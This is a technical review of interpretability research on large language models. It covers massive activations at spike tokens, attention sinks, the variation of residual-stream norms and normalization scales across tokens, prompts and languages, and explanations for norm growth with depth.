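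where $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $s$, and $s$ has length 1. The MLP therefore acts as a quadratic amplifier along one direction. Because of the square, a token with a cosine of 0.5 gets an output 100 times as large as a token with a cosine of 0.05.

This formula explains why spike dimensions always become large together, and in almost fixed proportions. The cosine is the same for every dimension, so the ratio between two spikes depends only on their eigenvalues. This is consistent with the measurements by Sun, Chen and colleagues, whose average values in LLaMA2-7B have a ratio of 1.70. In the single example above, 2,622 is 1.69 times 1,547 and 802 is 1.68 times 477, which suggests that the first two values are on one spike token and the other two on another.

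The formula also limits how much a spike can vary, because normalization removes differences in length and only the angle can change the output. The standard deviation of the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B is about 5.5% of its mean, which would correspond to a variation of less than 3% in the cosine.

### Why the first token becomes a spike token

Whether a token becomes a spike token depends much more on its position than on its identity. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each token in the vocabulary at position 0 in seven models, between 98.4% and 99.9% became spike tokens, depending on the model. The same tokens rarely did at later positions. Most of the exceptions at position 0 were rare characters whose embeddings had probably received few updates in training.

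This happens because the first token can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is therefore 1 in every head, and each attention block applies a linear map to its normalized input that is the same on every prompt. In the early layers, this map turns the first token's vector towards $s$, and the MLP then amplifies it.

Periods and newlines in the middle of a text can get into a state similar to that of the first token. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to the normalization's learned gain, so their normalized vectors are unusually long, and many early attention heads at these tokens attend mostly to the token itself. Such a token is then almost as isolated from its context as the first token.

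The first token can spike even when it is not a special start token. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found spikes on the first token in Qwen3-4B, which does not add a start token to its input. Heimersheim and Turner's explanation for the fall assumed that the same token always comes first. The explanation still roughly holds in models like this one, because different first tokens end up with nearly the same large entries.

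### Attention sinks without spikes

An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Baroni and colleagues found that 55% of attention heads in GPT-2 Medium give the first token at least 30% of their attention.

Sinks and spikes usually occur at the same tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that attention in LLaMA2-7B concentrates on the two spike tokens from layer 3 onwards, directly after the spikes appear. Attention scores are negative for most pairs of tokens but slightly positive for attention to spike tokens, so the softmax function, which turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, gives spike tokens most of the attention.

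Normalization helps explain this link. In LLaMA2-7B, dividing by a scale of 46 turns the two average spikes into about 55 and −33, but shrinks an entry of 0.2 to 0.004. The spike dimensions therefore dominate the normalized vector, and since their ratio is nearly fixed, the next sublayer receives almost the same input for every spike token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured cosine similarities close to 1 between different spike tokens after the early MLP. An attention head can then learn to give this shared vector a high score whenever no other token is relevant.

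But a model can have attention sinks without spikes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time. The "sandwich" layout adds a second normalization to the output of each block. A variant of this layout normalizes only the attention queries and keys instead of the whole attention input. DynamicTanh replaces the division in normalization with a bounded function applied to each entry separately. In the table, the sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

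| Normalization | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (baseline) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Sandwich | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Sandwich, queries and keys only | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

The spikes shrink by a factor of 7 to 41, while the sinks remain and perplexity barely changes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues therefore see spikes as a by-product of the pre-norm design, not a requirement for sinks or good language modelling.

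*The curious case of the bos token*, a LessWrong post, reports a similar result for a GPT-2-style model trained with a learned vector that replaces the first token's residual stream after each layer's MLP. The entries at the first token stayed between −3 and 3, but later tokens still gave it much of their attention.

Sandwich normalization does not always keep spikes small, however. Gemma-2-2B also normalizes the output of each block, yet the same post found a massive activation of about 3,000 at its first token. This spike grows gradually across all the layers, whereas the one in GPT-2 Small appears suddenly. The post suggests that the growth is gradual because the second normalization limits how much one block can add. A rough calculation supports this. After normalization, no entry can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is 48 at Gemma-2-2B's width of 2,304. The learned gain then multiplies the spike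 dimension by about 6, so one block can add at most about 290, and reaching 3,000 takes at least 11 blocks.

### One layer, one channel or one direction

Other papers from 2026 locate the cause of spikes more narrowly, but they do not fully agree. Shi and colleagues argue that massive activations emerge in a single layer, a pattern they found in models of different sizes and families. In Qwen3-4B, this is layer 7. They attribute the jump to the learned gain in the normalization before that layer's MLP and to the MLP itself. Before layer 7, the gain amplifies the first token about as much as the others. In layer 7, much more of the first token's vector falls on dimensions with a large gain, so its norm after normalization is larger than that of the other tokens, and the MLP then amplifies it further. They call the MLP the main driver and say the normalization regulates the size.

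The disagreement about the gain comes partly from how the equations are written. As the first section showed, the gain can be folded into the weights that follow it without changing any output. Sun, Canziani and colleagues therefore leave it out of their equations, so its effect becomes part of the MLP's matrices $S_k$. Shi and colleagues keep it separate and count it as a second cause.

The growth often happens in a single layer, but not in every model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues list two early blocks for Qwen2.5 7B, the MLPs of layers 4 and 5, and in Gemma-2-2B the growth is spread over the whole network.

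Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrow the trigger to a single entry of the MLP's input. They fed Llama 3.2 1B random five-token sequences and looked at the MLP in its second layer, where the spike appears. In one example, entry 894 of the first token's normalized vector was 8.8, and every other entry was below 2 in magnitude. At the other four tokens, entry 894 was between −0.8 and 1.1.

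To test whether this entry causes the spike, they gave the MLP random vectors and swapped the largest value into position 894. The output contained massive activations, but not when they swapped the largest value into position 0 or 1742 instead. The spike also grew with the value at position 894. It went from about 40 to about 400 as they drew the random vectors from distributions with more extreme values. They report a similar controlling entry in six models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

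Mao and colleagues also dispute a step in the explanation by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, namely that SiLU leaves spike tokens' vectors nearly unchanged. They found this in only one of their six models, and their own proof does not assume it. As the value $x$ of a single input entry grows, SiLU passes on the hidden units whose gate input is positive and shuts off the others, and the output approaches $x^2$ times a fixed vector. In Llama 3.2 1B, one hidden unit supplies almost all of that vector.

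Both explanations make the spike grow with the square of the input's component along a fixed direction. They describe the same trigger if the direction $s$ lies almost entirely along one axis, because the component is then nearly a single entry of the input, but they differ if $s$ is spread over many entries. The choice between them matters little for the normalization scale, because under either one, inputs with nearly the same trigger value produce nearly the same spike.

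The two studies of GPT-2 also disagree about which sublayer is responsible. Baroni and colleagues attribute the jump in layer 3 of GPT-2 Medium to attention. The LessWrong post finds that the MLP in layer 2 drives the growth of dimension 447 in GPT-2 Small, which reaches about 3,000. These are different models, so both could be right. In the experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, a model with only attention blocks developed smaller spikes, with a maximum of 637, that built up gradually over several layers. Compared with that gradual growth, a sevenfold jump in the norm from one attention block would be unusual.

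### How spikes develop during training

The spike dimensions are fixed in a trained model, but which dimensions they are depends on the random seed used in training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compares three 410-million-parameter Pythia models that differ only in training seed. The three largest entries at the sink token were in dimensions 357, 130 and 966 in one model, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the model the paper follows through training, the eventual top three dimensions had settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

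The size of a spike depends on the training settings, especially weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. McClendon and colleagues continued training from a checkpoint near the peak of the activations. The median magnitude of the entries kept rising without weight decay but fell by 11% with it, even though the learning rate stayed constant. In full training runs with different amounts of decay, the peak size of the massive activation was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay coefficient.

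Other groups have reported similar results. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their baseline model without weight decay, its largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275. When they trained it on twice as many tokens, the largest activation fell to 1,848, which is consistent with the activation rising and then declining during training. The LessWrong post also reports that the spike in pretrained GPT-2 fell from 3,000 to 1,000 when training continued, but the optimizer's state had been reset and the post leaves the drop unexplained.

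A large scale may itself be useful in training. Lengthening a vector hardly changes the forward computation, but it proportionally shrinks the gradient that reaches the vector, as the first section explained. McClendon and colleagues summarize a 2026 theory by Chen and colleagues, in which a sink token collects gradients from all the later tokens that attend to it, and a large scale keeps their sum small. In this theory, the scale matters more than which entries produce it.

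McClendon and colleagues tested this in a model with 51 million parameters. They removed large entries from the sink token one at a time and found that the gradient multiplied by the scale stayed nearly constant. Removing the massive activation changed the scale by only about 5%, because many other entries were of similar size, whereas in LLaMA2-7B two entries supply nearly the whole norm. McClendon and colleagues note that their models were trained much less than Pythia, and that in fully trained Pythia models a few entries are much larger than the rest. The result supports a role for the overall scale, but it may not hold in models where a few entries dominate the norm.

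### The scale at a spike token

At a given layer, the scale of the first token can be more than ten times that of its neighbours and still be nearly the same on every prompt. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest activations each vary by about 5.5% between sequences. If they rise and fall together, as their fixed ratio implies, the scale also varies by about 5.5%, which gives a scale of about 46 with a standard deviation of 2.6. In LLaMA2-13B, the two largest activations average −1,277.5 and −787.8 and vary by about 1%. They give a norm of about 1,500 and, at a width of 5,120, a scale of about 21 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Shi and colleagues found that the first token's vector in Qwen3-4B also had a similar norm and direction for inputs from different tasks.

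The scale at a spike token also changes little between layers. In LLaMA2-7B the spikes keep nearly the same values from layer 2 to layer 30, so one constant would be a fair approximation over that range. The norms of ordinary tokens usually grow over the same layers, so the ratio of spike norm to ordinary norm is largest right after the spike appears. This may be why Gahtan and colleagues found that the ratio in Llama 3.1 8B peaks as early as layer 2, at 310×.

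A frozen scale is very accurate at spike tokens for most changes. Removing an output of norm 10 from a stream of norm 2,970 changes the scale by at most 0.34%, whatever the output's direction. But removing one of the few blocks that write or cancel the spike changes the scale by a large factor.

In models like LLaMA2-13B, where only the first token has spikes, adding a separate constant for position 0 would solve most of the problem with a single fixed scale. In other models, the researcher first has to find the spike tokens in each text, because delimiters and words such as "of" occur at different positions. Different spike tokens can also need different constants. In the LLaMA2-7B example, the scales are about 48 and 15 if the four values belong to two tokens, as seems likely from their ratios.

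Other outliers can therefore still distort the average scale after the first token is left out. Suppose a 128-token prompt in LLaMA2-7B has a first token with a scale of 48, a period with a scale of 15, and 126 ordinary tokens with a scale of 0.4. The average over all 128 tokens is about 0.89, more than twice the scale of an ordinary token. Without the first token it is about 0.51, which is still 29% too high for the ordinary tokens.

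## Variation among ordinary tokens and across prompts

Apart from spike tokens, the tokens of a text have fairly similar normalization scales at any one layer. In most of the Llama and Qwen models measured, the scale's coefficient of variation is between 2% and 16%, depending on the text and the tokens sampled. But it is 53% in one Gemma model and 90% in a Llama base model.

The coefficient of variation of the normalization scale over tokens from several prompts reflects differences both between positions within a prompt and between prompts at the same position. Suppose the three tokens of one prompt have scales of 9, 10 and 11, and the three tokens of another have scales of 13.5, 15 and 16.5. The coefficient of variation is about 8% within each prompt, but about 22% over all six tokens because the average scale differs between the prompts, at 10 and 15.

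For prompts of equal length, the variance over all tokens equals the average variance within prompts plus the variance of the prompts' averages. If the total is small, both parts must be small, but a large total does not show whether the variation is mostly within prompts or between them.

### Norm concentration

Random vectors with many entries tend to have nearly the same length, an effect known as norm concentration. Suppose the $d$ entries of a vector are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each squared entry has mean 1 and variance 2, so the squared norm has mean $d$ and variance $2d$. Its coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{2d}/d = \sqrt{2/d}$. Taking the square root halves small relative differences, which gives

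$$\mathrm{CV}(\|x\|) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2d}}$$

At a width of 4,096, this is 1.1%.

The formula assumes that every direction carries the same variance. If direction $i$ has variance $\lambda_i$ instead, the squared norm has mean $\sum_i\lambda_i$ and variance $2\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, so the participation ratio takes the place of $d$:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

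The participation ratio is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variance. If 50 directions share the variance equally, the ratio is 50 and the norm has a spread of about 10%, regardless of the model's width.

These formulas also assume that the vectors average to zero. If all tokens share a constant vector $m$, and the part that varies is at right angles to it, only the varying part changes the norm. If $m$ supplies a share $s$ of the average squared norm, then

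$$\mathrm{CV}(\|x\|) \approx \frac{1-s}{\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{PR}}}$$

With a participation ratio of 50 and a share of 70%, the spread falls from 10% to 3%. Variation along $m$ adds to the spread. If $m$ has norm 400 and the component along it has a standard deviation of 20, this variation alone gives a spread of about 5%.

A small spread can therefore come from many independent directions or from a large shared vector, and trained models have large shared vectors. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) reports that the mean vector's share of the average squared norm rises with depth in six models, including GPT-2.

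*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) compares the norm of the mean vector with the total size of the variation around it, in 454 combinations of model and layer. If the ratio between them is $r$, the mean vector accounts for a share $s = r^2/(1+r^2)$ of the average squared norm. At $r = 3$ the share is 90%, so the norm varies only a tenth as much as the participation ratio alone would suggest. The ratio differed a great deal across the combinations, so the mean vector must do much more to keep the norm constant in some models than in others.

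### Forty prompts with similar endings

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured the spread in seven models, using 40 prompts per model and averaging over all layers after the embedding.

| Model | Width | Measured spread | $1/\sqrt{2d}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, instruct | 2,304 | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama 8B, instruct | 4,096 | 3.2% | 1.1% |
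| Llama 8B, base | 4,096 | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 4,096 | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 27B, instruct | 4,608 | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Qwen 14B, instruct | 5,120 | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Llama 70B, instruct | 8,192 | 2.5% | 0.8% |

The measured spreads are 2.3 to 3.2 times the value expected for independent entries. Guda fitted a power law to the instruction-tuned models, leaving out Llama 70B, and found that the spread scales as $d^{-0.50 \pm 0.18}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.80. The exponent matches the theoretical value of −0.5, and Guda concludes that the norms concentrate as the theory predicts.

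This is weak evidence for the theory. The fit uses five models whose widths differ by a factor of only 2.2, and the three with the same width, 4,096, differ by 0.7 percentage points. Llama 70B would be the best test because it is by far the widest. Extrapolating from Qwen 14B gives a spread of about 1.8%, but the measured value is 2.5%, the same as for the base model of half the width. Guda attributes this to running Llama 70B at 4-bit precision.

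Guda's other results make independent entries an unlikely explanation. On the same prompts, after removing the direction of the predicted token, the variation between prompts has a participation ratio of only about 4. Without a shared vector, the norms would then vary by about 35%, more than ten times the measured spread. When Guda removes the few directions in which prompts differ most, the rest of the stream has a participation ratio of 33 to 65, which would still give a spread of 9–12%. A shared vector must supply at least 90% of the squared norm to reduce the spread from 35% to 3%.

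The prompts were likely to produce such a vector because they come from a set of 14 questions, each in 16 wordings that ask for the same short answer. Guda reads the stream at the last token, and the sample prompts all end with "Final answer:", so the 40 tokens are probably all the same colon after very similar instructions. The norm changes little when the wording changes, but the figures don't measure how much it varies between the tokens of ordinary text.

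Guda argues that massive activations do not affect the conclusion, since they stay roughly constant across inputs and so contribute little variance. But a constant component still raises the average norm, which lowers the coefficient of variation. A model with a large constant component would appear to have concentrated norms even if the rest of its stream varied widely.

### Normalization does not fix the norm

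Guda expects norms to concentrate partly because normalization at every layer constrains them. But in a pre-norm model the stream itself is never normalized, as *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) points out. Gemma 2 also normalizes each block's output, but this doesn't fix the length of the sum.

Training could still favour similar norms. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, training adapts the size of a sublayer's output to the norm that is typical at that layer. A token with an unusual norm is therefore turned more or less than is normal at that layer. For example, an output of norm 40 at right angles to the stream turns a stream of norm 400 by 5.7° and a stream of norm 200 by 11.3°. Nobody seems to have tested whether this effect leads training to keep norms similar.

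### Ten kinds of text

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, sampled much more varied text from ten collections, including web pages, news articles, scientific papers, stories, online comments, questions and computer code. They recorded norms in seven models. The table shows the coefficient of variation three quarters of the way through each model, averaged over the ten collections.

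| Model | Last prompt token | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 15.4% | 365.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 12.5% | 140.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 89.6% | 126.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 15.7% | 149.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 13.7% | 220.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 11.0% | 478.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 21.1% | 99.6% |

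The figures for all prompt tokens are almost no help in judging variation among ordinary tokens, because they include the first token. If the first token of a 100-token prompt has 17 times the norm of each other token, the coefficient of variation is about 137% even when the other 99 norms are identical.

In the Llama and Qwen models, the norm at the last prompt token has a spread of 6–9% across prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the spread is 8.0%, two and a half times what Guda found in an instruct Llama of the same size, although Guda averaged over layers and these figures come from a single layer.

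The spread also depends on the kind of text. In these six models, it is lowest on biomedical questions or computer code, at about 5%, and highest on web pages or news articles, at 9–15%. One possible reason is that most questions end with a question mark, while a passage cut from a web page can end with any word.

The generated tokens are probably the best available evidence on ordinary text. In the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, the spread of their scales is 11–16%. These figures pool positions and prompts, so neither the typical spread within a prompt nor the spread between prompts can be much larger. However, text generated by a model could be more uniform than human writing. Using the average scale for all of these generated tokens would typically make the normalized inputs wrong by 11–16%.

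A few extreme tokens can produce a very large coefficient of variation, so the 90% figure for generated tokens in the base model does not necessarily mean that most of them vary widely in norm. If 1% of tokens have five times the norm of the rest, and the rest all have the same norm, the coefficient is 38%. Aparin and Gaintseva report only that the base model is less stable when it generates text freely.

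In Gemma-2-9B, the spread of the norm at the last prompt token ranges from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to the extra normalization in Gemma's design. But Guda found only 3.6% and 2.7% in two other Gemma 2 models with the same normalization, so it does not produce a large spread by itself. The difference may come from the last tokens, which were probably the same in all of Guda's prompts. If 5% of the prompts ended with a token that had five times the usual norm, the spread would be about 73%.

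Aparin and Gaintseva also measured how much the norm varies between prompts at each position. In the Llama and Qwen models, this spread is unusual at the first few positions and then levels off. The mean norm of generated tokens is nearly the same at every position in most of the instruction-tuned models, so position matters little after the first few tokens.

In a given model and layer, the norm at the first position is the same for all prompts that begin with the same token. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that the norm at position 0 had a standard deviation of exactly zero over eight prompts with the same start token, at every layer it measured in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. The vectors start to differ at position 1, where the prompts first differ.

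The spread at the last prompt token also depends on depth, and in all seven models it is smallest after the last layer. The vector at that point is the input to the final normalization, so a constant scale is most accurate there if it only needs to fit the last tokens of similar prompts.

Heimersheim and Turner plotted histograms of the norms at each layer of GPT-2 XL on a logarithmic axis, but did not publish a coefficient of variation. At the 4.5% growth per layer they measured, a token with a norm 12.5% above the average has the norm that is typical two to three layers later. Differences between ordinary tokens are therefore small compared with the nearly fivefold growth from layer 5 to layer 41.

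### Language, word frequency and content

A normalization scale does not always transfer between prompts in different languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured the mean residual stream norm at layer 32 of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. It ranged from 123.2 in Greek to 183.8 in Chinese. Dividing by the square root of the model's width, 5,120, gives scales of about 1.7 and 2.6. Using the Greek scale on Chinese text would make the normalized vectors about 49% too large on average.

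The mean norm was generally higher in languages that make up a larger share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. This does not show that the amount of training data causes the difference, because tokenizers often split words in less common languages into more pieces, so the tokens differ too. Yoo and colleagues adjusted the strength of their interventions to each language's mean norm.

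Word frequency affects norms at the start of the model. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that frequent tokens have much smaller embedding norms than rare ones. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) found a related pattern inside BERT, an older bidirectional model. The vectors that attention computes from rare words, before applying its weights, were longer than those from frequent words, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and vector norm.

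Neither result shows that the scale depends on frequency deep inside a modern model, because the embedding soon becomes a small part of the stream and BERT does not use the pre-norm design. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* also gives some reason to expect a weaker effect in deeper layers. The share of the variation that lies between different words, rather than between occurrences of the same word, falls from layer to layer. However, this result is about variation in the whole vector, not only in its length.

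The norm may also carry information about a token's context. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (2022) measured the distance between a token's contextual vector and a reference vector in RoBERTa and Llama 2. The squared distance grew roughly in proportion to how much the model's prediction differed from its prediction at the reference. If the reference is close to zero, a token would therefore have a longer vector when its context makes the next word very predictable or unusual.

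*The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) proposes that tokens that were hard to learn or important for reasoning have larger norms. During training, the updates to a hidden vector are largest when the model gives the correct next token a low probability, and the paper argues that these updates also make the vector longer. If so, a constant normalization scale measured on simple prose would be too small for difficult reasoning.

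There is evidence that the norm is similar across other kinds of content. Aparin and Gaintseva trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity from the norm alone, and these performed close to chance in all seven models. Classifiers that used only the vector's direction did about as well as those given the whole vector. A scale measured on positive reviews, for example, should therefore work about equally well on negative ones.

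### Evidence from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers often divide all the activations at a layer by one constant before training. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, chooses the constant at each location in the model so that the average squared norm is 1. Without this scaling, different layers and locations would need different training settings, because their typical norms differ by orders of magnitude. *Gemma Scope* also excludes start, end and padding tokens.

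Dividing by one number preserves the relative differences between token norms, and the autoencoder can learn from inputs with different norms, so this practice doesn't show that the scale is constant within a layer. A token with twice the norm and the same relative error contributes four times as much to the usual squared-error loss. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) avoids this imbalance by training on the stream after layer normalization, which gives every token about the same weight in the loss.

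Differences in norm can be large enough to affect which features an autoencoder selects. A feature's score usually depends on the input vector's length as well as its direction, so a long vector can score higher than a shorter one that points more closely in the feature's direction. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) finds that a standard autoencoder reconstructed some high-norm tokens at 9.5 times their actual norm, while a version that scores only direction reconstructed them at 0.55 times. That comparison covers only high-norm tokens, so it does not show how much typical tokens vary.

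Removing the spike tokens before making such measurements can also take more than excluding the first position. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction accounted for 97% of the variance in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, but 3% once they excluded the first position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a single direction still accounted for 99.7% of the variance even without the first position, which suggests that other tokens carried massive activations too.

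A threshold on the norm can catch spike tokens at any position. Delisle and Tan use ten times the median, but this would not exclude the high-norm tokens in the example above, where 1% of tokens had five times the usual norm and gave a coefficient of variation of 38%. Reporting the range that contains the middle 90% of norms would be more informative, because a few extreme tokens would hardly affect it.

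### Comparisons that nobody seems to have published

No published measurement seems to separate variation in the scale within prompts from variation between prompts, with spike tokens removed from both. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and recorded the vectors before and after every normalization layer, to study how the norm grows with depth and how far normalization turns each vector. The same recordings could also be used to measure how the scale varies within and between articles at every normalization layer.

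There also seems to be no comparison of mean scales across kinds of text in one language. Aparin and Gaintseva give the spread within each of their ten collections, but collections with similar spreads could have very different averages. The mean norm of each collection, excluding spike tokens, would show whether they do.

The effects of word frequency and prompt length on the norm also haven't been tested directly. A test of frequency would compare the norms of common and rare tokens at each layer, at similar positions and in similar contexts. A test of length would compare the norms for the same passage with different amounts of text before it. The steady norms at later positions suggest that the effect of length is small, but the prompts used for that result also differed in content.

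## Why the norm grows with depth

Adding a vector in an unrelated direction makes the residual stream longer, so some growth follows from geometry alone. But that growth is slow, and it slows further with depth. The steady exponential growth in GPT-2 XL requires later layers to produce larger outputs, and there are several competing explanations for why training leads to this.

### How one output changes the norm

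Let $r$ be the residual stream at one token and $f$ the output that a layer adds to it. Then

$$\|r+f\|^2 = \|r\|^2 + 2\,r\cdot f + \|f\|^2$$

Dividing by $\|r\|^2$ gives the growth factor $g$ in terms of two numbers. One is the relative size of the output, $a = \|f\|/\|r\|$, and the other is the cosine $c$ of the angle between $f$ and $r$:

$$g = \sqrt{1 + 2ac + a^2}$$

In GPT-2 XL, the residual stream norm grows by a factor of about 1.045 per layer. To produce this growth, a layer's output must be 30% as long as the stream if the two are at right angles, but only 4.5% as long if they point the same way. The required length is 22% of the stream's at a cosine similarity of 0.1, and 13% at 0.3.

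Adding an output shortens the stream only if the cosine between them, $c$, is below $-a/2$, where $a$ is the output's norm divided by the stream's. For an output 30% as long as the stream, the cosine has to be below −0.15. Cosines between random directions in 1,600 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.025, so an unrelated output of that size almost never shortens the stream.

If the outputs are unrelated to each other and all have the same length, each one adds the same amount to the squared norm. The norm then follows the square-root growth described earlier, and its growth factor falls towards 1. For the growth factor to stay constant, $a$ and $c$ must stay roughly constant, so the outputs must grow as fast as the stream.

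### Linear growth before training

In a pre-norm model with random weights, the sublayer outputs are nearly unrelated and nearly equal in size. Their sizes are similar because every sublayer reads an input of the same scale and the weights have the same variance at every layer. *Transformers Get Stable* (Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues, 2024) derives the variance of the stream through such a model and finds that it grows linearly with depth, so the scale grows with the square root of depth.

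Their formulas account for the similarity between tokens' vectors, which earlier analyses often ignored. An attention block averages over tokens, which cancels whatever the tokens do not have in common, so in the simplified formula the variance of its output is proportional to the correlation between tokens. The predictions were within 10% of simulated values for models of up to 768 layers.

Kedia and colleagues also found that the variance grew roughly linearly with depth in a 48-layer model after 100,000 training steps. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the variance in a pre-norm model with 1.5 billion parameters grew about linearly with depth before training, but exponentially afterwards. Neither paper resolves this conflict between the results for trained models, which could come from differences in the models, training settings or texts.

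Massive activations complicate the second result. Kim and colleagues connect them with the exponential growth, but in many models these activations jump at a few spike tokens and then stay level in later layers, while the norms of ordinary tokens rise steadily. A variance computed over both kinds of token doesn't separate their contributions to the growth.

### Two ways to produce larger outputs

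Normalization removes the length of a sublayer's input, so a longer stream doesn't by itself make the sublayer's output longer. Heimersheim and Turner therefore considered two ways the outputs could grow along with the stream in GPT-2 XL.

One explanation for longer layer outputs at greater depth is that later layers have larger weights or larger learned gains. Another is that some property of the stream, such as the number of features present, survives normalization and affects the length of the output. For example, suppose two input vectors have the same length, but one contains a single feature and the other contains two weaker ones. If an MLP has one neuron per feature, and each neuron outputs 1 whenever its feature is present, the second vector activates two neurons. If those neurons write in nearly orthogonal directions, the output is about 1.4 times as long.

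The second way has a limit, because a sublayer reads a vector of fixed length and so, for fixed weights, its output has a maximum length. If the weights and gains stayed below the same bound at every layer, the norm could grow at most linearly over many layers. Exponential growth can continue only if the weights or gains also grow with depth, although 36 layers may be too few to reach the limit.

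#### The attention test

When its attention weights are fixed, an attention head applies one matrix, its OV matrix, to the normalized vector of every token it attends to. Heimersheim and Turner computed the Frobenius norm of this matrix for all 25 heads in each layer. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, which equals the root mean square length of the output for random inputs whose entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1.

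These norms grew roughly exponentially, at about the same rate as the actual attention output. The constant bias vector that attention adds was negligible except in the last layers. This supports larger weights as the explanation, but when Heimersheim and Turner applied all the OV matrices in a layer to the same random vector and added the results, the sum was about five times as long as the actual attention output.

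They suggest that attention to the first token could explain part of the gap, if that token's vector leads to a small output. This is plausible, since many heads in GPT-2 Medium attend heavily to the first token. The calculation also left out averaging over different tokens, which shortens the output. They warn that random vectors may be a poor model of the residual stream.

#### The MLP test

Heimersheim and Turner fed random vectors with mean 0 and variance 1 into the MLP of each layer. The outputs were much larger than the real MLP outputs, and they grew exponentially at the same rate as the real ones only from layer 30 to layer 43. Because only the weights differed between layers, some of the growth must come from the weights.

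It was harder to find which part of the weights causes the growth. None of the norms of the MLP's weight matrices or bias vectors grew by 4.5% per layer. But the fraction of neurons with a positive input to their activation function did grow exponentially from about layer 5 to layer 20. This fraction rose for random vectors as well as for real ones, so the rise also reflects the weights. Random vectors activated about four times as many neurons as real ones, which helps explain why the outputs for random vectors were too large.

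These two findings cover different layers. The activation rate rises in the first half of the model, while the outputs for random inputs match the expected rate only in the second half. Heimersheim and Turner concluded that a large part of the growth comes from the weights, but said they didn't fully understand how.

#### Adding outputs that point along the stream

Heimersheim and Turner also tested whether the outputs are unrelated to the stream. If so, the variances of the outputs and the stream would add, and the norm in GPT-2 XL would grow far less than it does. If the outputs were perfectly aligned with the stream, it would grow far more. The outputs must therefore point partly along the stream, but they did not measure the angle. By the formula above, an output with a positive cosine can have a norm below 30% of the stream's and still produce 4.5% growth.

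#### Weight decay and the learned gain

Larger weights in later layers are surprising because weight decay penalizes large weights during training. Heimersheim and Turner first inferred from the growth that large weights must be useful enough to outweigh the penalty. They later added that training code often exempts the normalization's gains from weight decay, so the gains could enlarge the outputs without being penalized. Their software folds the gains into the weights that follow, so they can't tell from their tests whether the gains or the weight matrices are large.

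*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter et al., 2025) also identifies the gains as the likely source of the growth, for the same reason. In LLaMA-2 7B, the gains before the MLPs rise with depth, which fits this explanation. A Llama-type MLP multiplies two functions of its input, so doubling the gain roughly quadruples the output of a strongly active neuron.

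### Proposed reasons for the growth

#### Old content is easier to outweigh than to cancel

Heimersheim and Turner favour the explanation that sublayers outweigh old content in the stream instead of deleting it. To delete a vector $v$, a sublayer has to write $-v$, but its normalized input does not contain the length of $v$. Writing new content that is a little larger than the old has a similar effect, because the old content becomes a smaller share of the stream.

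Approximate cancellation may not be hard, even though exact cancellation is. Suppose a component always makes up a tenth of the stream, and a sublayer has learned to cancel it at the typical norm of 400 by writing a vector of length 40 in the opposite direction. At a token with norm 450, the component has length 45 and the sublayer removes 40, leaving 11% of the component. In the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models of the previous section, the norms of generated tokens had a spread of 11–16%, so such a sublayer would typically remove more than 80% of the component.

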